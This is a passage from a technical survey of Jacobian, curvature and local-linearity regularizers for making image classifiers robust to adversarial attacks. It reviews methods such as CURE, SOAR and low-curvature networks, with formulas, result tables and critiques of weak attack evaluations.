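Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks Using Jacobian Regularization*, apply the Frobenius penalty in a second stage of training, after the network has learned to classify. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, and reported better robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. All three attacks are weaker than PGD with many steps and random starts, and much weaker than AutoAttack, which came out two years later.

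Hoffman and colleagues applied the penalty from the start of training, with λ = 0.01. They chose this value on MNIST for its clean accuracy and robustness to random noise, and kept it for CIFAR-10 without tuning. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent and the average Frobenius norm on the test set for small convolutional networks.

| Regularizer | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
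|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The penalty reduces the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on both datasets, with no loss of accuracy on MNIST and a loss of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network uses ReLU, so a ReLU network can reach a small Jacobian at the test images even though double backpropagation ignores how region boundaries move. Varga and colleagues likewise report no optimization problems that they could trace to the jumps in the penalty. Neither result rules out steep regions just beyond the images.

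Hoffman and colleagues infer from the smaller Jacobian norm that the margins have grown, but the logits may have shrunk too, so attacks are needed to test the inference. They attacked 1,000 test images per network and recorded the l2 distance at which each attack first changed the prediction. Their PGD moved each pixel in steps of 1/255, up to a total of 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no distance limit.

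They present robustness only as curves. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone did better than their adversarial training against both attacks, and combining the two did better still. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also helped against Carlini–Wagner, but the results under PGD were mixed when they combined it with adversarial training. Across different values of λ, they found the penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool the network without much loss of clean accuracy.

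The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence about seven-step PGD training at the size of the test attack, because the adversarially trained baseline used single FGSM steps of random size up to 0.01 on pixels from 0 to 1. On MNIST, that is at most a twelfth of the perturbation allowed in the PGD test and a thirtieth of the customary 0.3.

The attacks have problems too. Beyond a certain distance, Carlini–Wagner failed on some images for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, since it can turn the image into one of another class. Hoffman and colleagues concede that they had not tuned the attack carefully. They also suggest that PGD may overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example because the penalty simplifies the loss surface that the attack searches.

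On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at each of three penalty strengths, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, with one run each. Robustness to both attacks improved, but they saw no improvement under random noise. They did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained one.

### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

The Frobenius norm is a convenient stand-in for whatever an attacker can exploit. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training Is a Form of Data-Dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, show which norm matches which attack. Let f(x) be the vector of logits. The *operator norm* ‖J‖_{p→q} is the largest l_q length of Jδ that a perturbation δ of l_p length one can produce. In a ReLU network, f is linear within each region of the input space, so if the whole epsilon-ball lies in one region,

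$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q=\epsilon\,\|J\|_{p\to q}$$

For J = diag(3, 1) and an l2 attack of size 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, 0), which changes the logits by 0.3, or 0.1 times the spectral norm of J. Training the network to keep its logits stable under this attack is therefore the same as penalizing the spectral norm of J at each training image. The regularization is "data-dependent" because J varies from image to image, whereas a bound on the weight matrices applies to every input.

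The title is broader than the theorem, which covers an attacker who maximizes the change in the logits. Standard adversarial training instead maximizes the cross-entropy, which depends on the label. The equality holds exactly only when the attack ball lies inside one linear region, and at customary attack sizes the ball usually crosses many. Outside that setting, the operator norm is a first-order approximation, like the dual norm of the loss gradient.

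To maximize the change in the logits, PGD multiplies the current perturbation δ by J, converts the result into a direction for the logits, multiplies that by Jᵀ to return to the input, and moves δ in the resulting direction. With very large steps, this is the *power method*, a standard way to compute a matrix's largest stretching factor. Each round requires a product with J and another with Jᵀ, and must wait for the previous round to finish, so a penalty computed this way saves less time over adversarial training than a one-pass penalty does.

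### The two-to-infinity norm

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give a counterexample to the power method for the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of a matrix's longest row. For diag(2, 1), this norm is 2. The power method starts from a random vector (a, b), multiplies it by the matrix to get (2a, b), and keeps only the entry that is larger in absolute value. If |b| exceeds 2|a|, the method picks the second row in every round and returns 1 however long it runs. This happens with probability 0.295 when a and b are normally distributed.

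Their replacement applies Hutchinson's idea to the diagonal of a matrix instead of its trace. They arrange the Jacobian with one row per colour value and one column per class, which is Jᵀ in the notation used here. The diagonal of JᵀJ holds the squared length of each row. The algorithm draws a vector X of random signs and multiplies it entry by entry with JᵀJX, which gives the diagonal on average. It averages several draws, finds the largest entry, and then computes the length of the corresponding row exactly.

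A penalty on this norm acts on the single colour value that affects the logits most. The norm equals the one-to-two norm of J, so by Roth and colleagues' identity the penalty corresponds to an attacker with an l1 limit. Tsyganov and colleagues use four random draws in training, so the estimate is rough. On random 5,000 × 5,000 matrices whose largest squared row length was 10% above the next, the algorithm needed about 400 products to become reliable. In a network, four draws will probably often find a long row but not the longest.

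They trained WideResNet-16-10 networks on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD, averaged over three runs:

| Penalty on the Jacobian | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| Frobenius norm, one projection | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5 | 23.4 |

On TinyImageNet, the spectral and infinity-norm penalties, computed with three rounds of the power method, gave 20.0% and 19.7%, slightly less than training without a penalty. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about the same with the Frobenius, spectral and infinity-norm penalties as without any, between 75.5% and 75.8%.

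The PGD attack had two steps and a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size for CIFAR images. It is too weak to measure robustness, because even the undefended network still classified a fifth of the TinyImageNet images correctly. Gains of about three points under this attack show that the penalty changes the network, but not that it would help against a stronger attack. Tsyganov and colleagues compared the penalty only with other Jacobian penalties, so the gap between it and adversarial training is unknown.

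### Penalizing each layer separately

The layer-wise approximation that Gu and Rigazio chose for its speed has returned as a general regularizer. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalizes

$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \sigma'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2$$

where z_i^{(ℓ)} is the weighted sum that enters neuron i of layer ℓ, W_i^{(ℓ)} holds that neuron's weights and σ′ is the slope of its activation function. The Jacobian of one layer is its weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of its neuron, so the inner sum is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian. No random projection or double backpropagation is necessary, because a forward pass supplies everything in the formula.

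The layer-wise penalty limits the Jacobian of the whole network, but only loosely. The Frobenius norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and the geometric mean of the squared layer norms is at most their arithmetic mean. So if the average squared norm of L layers is m, the squared norm of the whole Jacobian is at most m to the power L. The bound ignores cancellation between layers, so the penalty also shrinks large slopes that other layers would cancel. Hoffman and colleagues cite this extra restriction to explain why earlier layer-wise penalties lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness only marginally.

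Martnishn compared six regularizers in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks, covering four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds. With λ fixed at about 0.003, DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%. Dropout averaged 76.55%, spectral normalization (which limits each layer's spectral norm) 76.43%, an input-gradient penalty 76.36% and no regularizer 76.27%. DREG's leads over dropout and spectral normalization were not statistically significant.

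Martnishn concludes that the two layer-wise methods outperform the rest. The averages only partly support this, since dropout beat spectral normalization overall and spectral normalization had the lowest accuracy on clean data. DREG's largest advantage over the average of the other methods was 1.29 points, on an MNIST training set of 3,500 images with 40% of the labels corrupted. Martnishn tested label noise and random signal noise but no adversarial attacks, and warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

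### Uses beyond image classification

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, use reinforcement learning to fine-tune *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They penalize the squared gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the observation, up to a cap. They call this Jacobian regularization, but it is closer to the penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, because when the model chooses among discrete actions, the log-probability of the chosen action is minus the cross-entropy with that action as the label. The gradient therefore shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its choice. Another term limits how far the average action can move in each update.

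They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and measured the share of tasks completed. They compared it with RIPT-VLA, a similar reinforcement-learning procedure without the two penalties.

| Disturbance | RIPT-VLA (%) | With both penalties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of image change, averaged | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Random noise in the movements, averaged over three levels | 50.5 | 54.8 |
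| Image rotation and movement noise together | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Adjusting the training noise to the model's success rate raised the last figure to 82.1%, a larger gain than the penalties gave without this adjustment. Zhang and colleagues also report that removing either penalty lowered the success rate under combined disturbances, but they show this only in a plot. The disturbances were random shifts, rotations, colour changes and noise, with no search for the worst case, so the results apply to noisy cameras and motors rather than to attackers.

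The Frobenius penalty can also shorten the delay in *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes to test data only much later. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) estimate the norm by adding Gaussian noise with variance s² to each input coordinate, squaring the length of the resulting change in the logits, and dividing by s². The average of this quantity approaches ‖J‖_F² as s goes to zero. The method avoids double backpropagation and, like other finite differences, can detect the region boundaries of a ReLU network. In ten runs on each task, the penalty cut the average time to generalization from 2,070 epochs to 329 on MNIST and from 265 to 166 on modular addition. The paper's adversarial test used a kernel method for tabular data without a Jacobian penalty, and a change of starting point reduced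 the success rate of PGD from 71.6% to 68.3%.

Tsyganov and colleagues replaced the weight decay of the recommender model UltraGCN with a penalty on the two-to-infinity norm of its matrix of predicted user–item scores. The attacker perturbs the vectors that represent users and items rather than an input. On three datasets, the two versions had similar ranking quality without an attack, and the version with the norm penalty lost less under moderate and strong attacks.

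Martnishn's experiments include two text sentiment datasets, SST-5 and Yelp5, in which each example is a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding size of BERT and similar language models. DREG was 0.15 points better than the average of the other regularizers on SST-5 and 0.02 points worse on Yelp5.

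## Curvature penalties

A penalty on the input gradient or the Jacobian flattens the loss at the training image but does not limit how fast the loss steepens further out. In the penalized Swin Transformer, for example, curvature rose sharply just beyond the clean image. Curvature penalties act on the second-order term of the loss's Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the input Hessian.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues arrived at such a penalty by studying how adversarial training changes H. They took ResNet-18 networks that already classified CIFAR-10 and SVHN well and fine-tuned them on DeepFool adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They started from trained networks to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from everything else that happens during training.

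### Measuring the eigenvalues

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 eigenvalues. Finding them does not require the full matrix, only its products with vectors z, and two input gradients give such a product approximately:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)}{h}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately kept the step h finite. The exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, even if the gradient changes sharply between linear regions. A finite step measures how much the gradient changes over a neighbourhood of the image, which matters more to an attacker.

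They computed the sorted eigenvalues at 100 random test images and averaged them. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller on both datasets. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also looked flatter.

### How curvature limits robustness

Their Theorem 1 relates curvature to the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a two-class classifier. Let t be the loss at which the prediction flips, which is log 2 for the log loss, and let c = t − ℓ(x) be the *loss gap*, the rise in loss that an attacker needs. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed positive) and u its unit eigenvector. If the loss is exactly quadratic around x, the shortest fooling perturbation δ* in l2 satisfies

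$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)\le\|\delta^*\|\le\frac{|g^{\top}u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g^{\top}u)^2}}-1\right)$$

For the lower bound, a perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + νa²/2, and setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the left-hand side. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u, which raises the loss by |gᵀu|a + νa²/2.

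The table gives the guaranteed distance for a loss gap of 1, next to the distance that the gradient alone would predict. (The numbers are only illustrative, because with two classes and the log loss the gap cannot exceed 0.69.)

| Gradient norm | Largest curvature ν | Distance predicted from the gradient | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 |
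| 0 | 8 | unlimited | 0.5 |

The last row shows why a small gradient is not enough for robustness. The gradient is zero at the image, so to first order no perturbation raises the loss. But as ‖g‖ goes to zero, both bounds tend to √(2c/ν), which is 0.5 here, so an attacker who moves that far along u always succeeds. Even if a gradient penalty reached exactly zero at this image, the image would be no safer than one with gradient norm 1 and curvature 4.

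The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With gradient norm 1 and ν = 4, the shortest fooling perturbation is between 0.50 and 0.61 for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for a cosine of 0.90. The bounds are therefore fairly tight, but only for the quadratic model, which uses the curvature at x. A real loss can curve more sharply farther from x.

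### The CURE penalty

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature directly. They call the method CURE, for curvature regularization. It starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the trace of H². By the same argument as for the Jacobian estimator, a random vector z of independent standard normal numbers gives this trace on average:

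$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)=\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2\approx\frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\|^2$$

Every new z needs another input gradient, and random directions are a poor use of that computation when only a few eigenvalues are large. If a single eigenvalue ν dominates, a random unit vector picks up on average 1/3,072 of ν². The gradient direction, with its average cosine of 0.43, picks up at least 18%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replaced the random vector with a single direction, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖, which is the FGSM direction scaled to length one. They tried the gradient itself too, with almost identical results, and chose the sign version because they were defending against l-infinity attacks. The factor 1/h² goes into the penalty weight γ, which leaves

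$$\ell(x)+\gamma\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\|^2$$

In code:

```
g       = grad(sum(loss at x), x), keeping the graph
z       = sign(g) / length of sign(g);  treat z as a constant
g_far   = grad(sum(loss at x + h * z), x), keeping the graph
penalty = sum of (g_far - g) ** 2 over each image
total   = mean(loss at x + gamma * penalty)
```

This method penalizes the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the perturbed point, whereas FGSM training minimizes the loss at the perturbed point.

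CURE does not penalize the gradient directly, since a steep linear loss has no curvature. Reducing curvature still limits the gradient, because cross-entropy cannot be negative. If the curvature is at most ν around x, a step of length ‖g‖/ν against the gradient g lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2ν). This decrease cannot exceed ℓ(x), so ‖g‖² ≤ 2νℓ(x). At a clean loss of 0.1, reducing ν from 12 to 1 lowers the largest possible gradient norm from 1.55 to 0.45.

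Training starts from a normally trained network and runs for 20 epochs using Adam, with a learning rate that falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The step h rises linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then stays constant. The weight γ is 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28×10. For SVHN, h is 1.25 and γ rises from 4 to 8 to 12.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, h = 1.5 moves each colour value by 0.027, about 1/300 of the attack size. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same h would move each value by 6.9/255, close to the attack size of 8/255. That fits their aim of measuring curvature over the attacker's neighbourhood much better. Anyone who reimplements the method has to determine which scale was used, because both h and γ depend on it.

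"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" counts two backward passes for the CURE penalty, against about ten for a strong adversary. This count leaves out the forward passes and the double backpropagation. Each of the two input gradients takes about four passes by Etmann's count, so a CURE step takes about eight, as many as three-step adversarial training. Most of the saving in computation comes from CURE's short fine-tuning.

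### Results and a later rerun

The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack is twenty-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD at 12/255 on SVHN. The adversarial-training figures come from earlier publications by other groups.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: clean | Robust | CIFAR-10, WideResNet: clean | Robust | SVHN, ResNet-18: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.9 |
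| CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 | 83.1 | 41.4 | 91.1 | 28.4 |
| PGD adversarial training | 79.4 | 43.7 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 93 | 33 |

CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4, 4.4 and 4.6 points of robust accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because adversarial training has effects beyond the second order, or because they chose γ and h poorly. PGD with 100 steps and the gradient-free attack SPSA found few adversarial examples against CURE that the twenty-step attack had missed.

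"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" mainly claims that low curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. During fine-tuning with CURE, curvature fell while robust accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalues resembled those after adversarial fine-tuning. An estimate of the full sum of squared eigenvalues also fell, although the penalty covers only one direction per image. This is good evidence that low curvature is not just a by-product of adversarial training. However, the penalty also tends to reduce the size of the gradient, so the results do not separate the effect of curvature from that of gradient size.

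Qin and colleagues reran the published CURE model in 2019 under a stronger attack. It maximizes the gap between each wrong logit in turn and the correct one, takes 200 steps with Adam, and restarts from 20 random points. The model kept 37.57% accuracy, and the published adversarially trained model kept 44.54%. They then retrained both methods on two wider networks, with softplus in place of ReLU:

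| Network (softplus) | CURE: clean (%) | CURE: robust (%) | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Adversarial training: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-8 | 84.31 | 45.43 | 85.11 | 48.79 |
| WideResNet-40-8 | 84.45 | 45.51 | 85.27 | 49.79 |

CURE gained about eight points, and its gap to adversarial training shrank from 7.0 points to 3.4 on the first network and 4.3 on the second. Smooth activations should help a penalty that relies on double backpropagation, but Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement over published results largely to a better learning-rate schedule. They also trained for 110 epochs, so the stronger CURE model lost the advantage of a short fine-tuning run.

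Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) report in *SOAR* that they could not reproduce the published results with either the public code or their own.

### Searching for the direction of highest curvature

CURE assumes that the gradient points in a direction of high curvature. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, search for the worst direction instead, and they measure curvature on the margin f, the correct logit minus a wrong one, rather than on the loss. Let m be the margin at the image and G the l_q norm of its gradient there, where l_q is dual to the attack norm l_p. Their theorem states that, for every distance R, a perturbation that changes the prediction must be at least as large as the smaller of R and D(R), with

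$$D(R)=\frac{m}{G+\tfrac12\,R\,K_R}$$

Here K_R is the largest curvature of f within distance R of the image, measured by the l_p-to-l_q operator norm of its Hessian. With a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 4, the best R is 0.5, the same distance as in the table above. But this bound needs no quadratic model, because K_R covers the whole neighbourhood. An upper bound on K_R would therefore give a certificate.

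Training does not preserve the guarantee, because Mustafa and colleagues replace K_R with the curvature at the image, which is accurate only if f is nearly quadratic. They add this curvature to a penalty on the gradient of each margin. To estimate it, they start from a random vector v and take ten gradient steps that increase ‖Hv‖, rescaling v to length one each time. They repeat this for every wrong class, so with ten classes each image needs 90 steps, each with at least one Hessian–vector product. This takes far more computation than the attack in seven-step adversarial training.

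The experiments covered only two small problems, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and used the worse result of two PGD attacks with 50 steps and 10 restarts. On MNIST, adding the curvature term to the gradient penalty helped only at perturbation sizes above 4.0. On Fashion-MNIST, the full penalty beat the gradient penalty but did worse than adversarial training up to that size. These small-scale results show that the method can work, but not that it is a practical substitute for adversarial training.

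### SOAR and the problem of confident predictions

Ma and colleagues keep both the gradient and the Hessian. Their penalty, second-order adversarial regularization or SOAR, comes from maximizing the whole second-order expansion inside the epsilon-ball. For an l-infinity attack this maximization is NP-hard, so they enlarge the box of radius ε to the l2 ball of radius √d·ε that encloses it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that ball has radius 1.74. They then collect the derivatives in one matrix with d + 1 rows,

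$$M=\begin{bmatrix}H & g\\ g^{\top} & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

and bound the loss under attack by ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1)·E‖Mz‖ − ½, where z is a vector of standard normal numbers. A finite difference of two gradients supplies the product with H, as in CURE.

The bound is loose because the l2 ball contains far stronger attacks than the box. At the end of training, PGD reached an average loss of 20.15 in the ball and 7.0 in the box. It is also not always an upper bound, because the proof equates the average of ‖Mz‖ with the Frobenius norm of M. That norm is the root mean square of ‖Mz‖, and the average can be up to 20% smaller.

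A more serious problem appears in logistic regression, where H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ and p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) goes to zero as the model becomes certain. In the earlier example with w = (2, −1), the only non-zero eigenvalue of H is 0.98, and multiplying the weights by ten lowers it to 0.02 without moving the decision boundary. Like the gradient, the curvature at the image can therefore disappear just because the model becomes more confident.

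Ma and colleagues saw this in deep networks. When they computed the penalty at the clean image or at a random nearby point, the networks gave their top class an average probability of at least 99.98% on test images, and the penalty stopped working. To address this, they moved each image by one PGD step of size ε/2 and computed both the loss and the penalty there.

The table covers ResNet-10s trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255. It includes a first-order version, which penalizes the l1 norm of the gradient at a one-step PGD point. The last three columns are for attacks from AutoAttack.

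| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Cross-entropy attack (%) | Logit-difference attack (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD training | 80.64 | 42.86 | 41.57 | 38.99 | 47.84 |
| First-order penalty | 65.84 | 32.28 | 31.15 | 27.56 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 53.40 | 18.25 | 35.94 |

Under PGD, SOAR appears to beat adversarial training by 13 points. Under an attack on logit differences, its accuracy falls to 18.25%, which is less than half that of adversarial training and lower than that of the first-order penalty it was meant to improve on. At 4/255, its accuracy under this attack is still lower than adversarial training's, at 52.64% compared with 60.11%.

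Ma and colleagues offer three explanations: the network may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy, it may partly mask its gradients, or the second-order approximation may hold only for smaller attacks. They argue that masking cannot be the only cause, since gradient-free attacks do not reduce accuracy to zero. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces accuracy to 20 points below its level under PGD, so the cross-entropy gradients are clearly misleading. SOAR's high confidence also suggests masking. Even with the one-step start, its average top probability was 97.7%, against 98.1% for an ordinary network and 70.3% for an adversarially trained one.

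### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the curvature by the gradient norm:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\|H\|_2}{\|g\|_2+\text{a small constant}}$$

Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this *normalized curvature* almost unchanged. In the logistic example it equals p‖w‖, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It therefore rises from 1.6 to 22.4 when the weights grow tenfold, while the ordinary curvature falls almost to zero.

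Penalizing κ directly would need triple passes through the network, so Srinivas and colleagues limit it through the architecture. They prove that κ for the whole network is at most a sum over layers, in which each layer contributes its own normalized curvature, multiplied by its width and by the slopes of the layers before it. Linear layers have no curvature, which leaves two things to control, the bend of the activations and the slopes of the linear layers. For the activations they use a *centered softplus*,

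$$s_0(u;\beta)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta u}}{2}$$

which approaches ReLU for large β and the straight line u/2 as β goes to zero. Plain softplus would grow without limit as β goes to zero. They fix the largest stretching factor of every convolution and fully connected layer at one, and cap that of each batch-normalization layer at a learnable γ. The penalty is a weighted sum of the β values and the logarithms of the γ values. It needs no double backpropagation, and it limits curvature at every input, including inputs outside the training set.

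The models are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and attacked with l2 PGD. Accuracies are in percent, the gradient norm and κ are averaged over the test set, and times are in seconds per epoch.

| Training | Clean | Attack 0.1 | Attack 0.2 | Gradient norm | κ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.42 | 37.55 | 16.11 | 19.66 | 270.9 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.16 | 39.72 | 17.66 | 22.04 | 69.5 | 160 |
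| Gradient penalty | 77.20 | 61.06 | 38.09 | 8.86 | 89.5 | 270 |
| Both | 77.29 | 63.36 | 42.70 | 9.87 | 25.3 | 350 |
| CURE | 76.48 | 61.28 | 39.04 | 8.86 | 116.3 | 500 |
| Three-step PGD training, size 0.1 | 76.96 | 64.70 | 44.98 | 7.99 | 63.8 | 500 |

Low curvature alone adds only about two points of accuracy under attack, because the gradient stays as steep as before. This is the opposite of the theorem's case of a small gradient with high curvature. Combining low curvature with a gradient penalty gives 4.6 points more than the gradient penalty alone at attack size 0.2, and comes within 2.3 points of adversarial training while taking 70% as long. All of these attacks are small, with an l2 radius of at most 0.2 compared with the customary 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the table is weak evidence about larger ones.

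CURE did no better than the gradient penalty at lowering curvature. Its average Hessian norm was 979, compared with 777 for the gradient penalty and 6,062 for the ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues explain the gradient penalty's effect by splitting the Hessian of the loss into two parts, one that depends on the Jacobian of the logits and one that depends on their second derivatives. The gradient penalty shrinks the Jacobian part. CURE took as long to train as three-step adversarial training, which is consistent with the count of eight passes.

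They also prove that the gradient norm can grow by a factor of at most e^{rκ} over a distance r, where κ is the largest value nearby. At κ = 25.3, the lowest average they reached, the bound allows a 13-fold increase over a distance of 0.1. The theory explains why lower curvature helps but guarantees little for these networks.

Gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found for the gradient, but κ was nearly the same on both. The logistic example suggests that this is because confidence on the training images shrinks the gradient and the Hessian by nearly the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

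### Curvature penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses curvature control mostly for purposes other than classification under attack. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast the norms of successive input derivatives grow with order, and penalizes higher-order derivatives to slow that growth. On Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 30% of labels corrupted, the penalty lowered the growth rate by 41% and raised test error only from 32.25% to 32.47%. On clean MNIST, accuracy stayed near 97.8% while calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.012 to 0.008.

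Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, aim to keep attribution maps, such as saliency maps, stable when an attacker slightly alters the image. They estimate that explicit curvature penalties take about four times the computation of ordinary training, and propose a large learning rate as a less computationally demanding alternative. Stochastic gradient descent with large steps tends to settle where the loss is flat as a function of the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this flatness carries over to the input, so a larger learning rate reduces the largest eigenvalue of H on average. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio of layer activations to their input sensitivity does not fall as the learning rate rises.

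In their tests on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the large learning rate made gradient-based maps more stable with almost no extra computation, though an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy. The benefit often did not extend to maps built from a transformer's softmax attention weights. Stable gradients do not guarantee robust predictions. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues had a quarter of the ordinary network's normalized curvature but were almost as easy to fool.

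## Local linearity penalties

Gradient and curvature penalties constrain derivatives at or close to the training image, so the loss can still be nonlinear elsewhere in the epsilon-ball. A local linearity penalty measures that nonlinearity directly, as the gap between the loss at a perturbed image and its first-order approximation around the training image.

Qin and colleagues trained on clean images and used a local linearity penalty as the defence. Later work mostly trains on one-step attacks and adds the penalty to keep that training from collapsing, which is a much less demanding use.

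### The local linearity error

Let g again be the input gradient at x. For a perturbation δ, the *local linearity error* is

$$E(\delta)=\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}g\,\big|$$

and γ(ε, x) is its largest value over the epsilon-ball. Proposition 4.1 of Qin and colleagues states that, for every δ in the ball,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}g|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

To prove this, we write the change in loss as δᵀg plus the remainder ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀg. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of the change is at most |δᵀg| + E(δ), and E(δ) is at most γ by definition. The proof needs only a gradient at x and assumes nothing about second derivatives.

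Under an l-infinity attack, |δᵀg| is at most ε‖g‖₁, so the loss under attack is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. This is the first-order penalty derived earlier plus a correction for everything the first-order argument ignores. In the logistic example at ε = 0.5, the correction closes the loophole that allowed a model to lower its penalty by becoming more confident:

| Weights | Clean loss | ε‖g‖₁ | γ | Sum | True attacked loss |
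|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.313 | 0.403 | 0.257 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| (10, −5) | 0.007 | 0.050 | 2.522 | 2.579 | 2.579 |

Multiplying the weights by five cuts the gradient term to an eighth but raises γ tenfold. The bound is exact here because the same corner of the box maximizes both terms. In a deep network, the two maxima usually lie at different points, so the bound overestimates the attacked loss.

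### When the linearity error is enough by itself

If a loss is perfectly linear but steep, γ is zero and the attack still succeeds, so for a general loss function the bound needs a gradient term as well as γ. With cross-entropy, steep logits make the loss curved, so a small γ also limits the gradient.

Qin and colleagues show this with a quadratic model of the loss, whose second-order term is ½δᵀGδ with

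$$G=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J$$

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits and p the vector of predicted probabilities. G is the Hessian that the loss would have if the logits were linear in the input. A perturbation changes the logits by Δz = Jδ, and δᵀGδ is the variance of these changes across classes, weighted by p. The first-order change in the loss, δᵀg, is the weighted average of the changes minus the change in the correct logit. Because the correct class contributes its own squared deviation to the variance with weight p_y, the variance is at least p_y(δᵀg)². If the quadratic model is exact, half the variance is the linearity error, which is at most γ. Hence

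$$|\delta^{\top}g|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p_y}}$$

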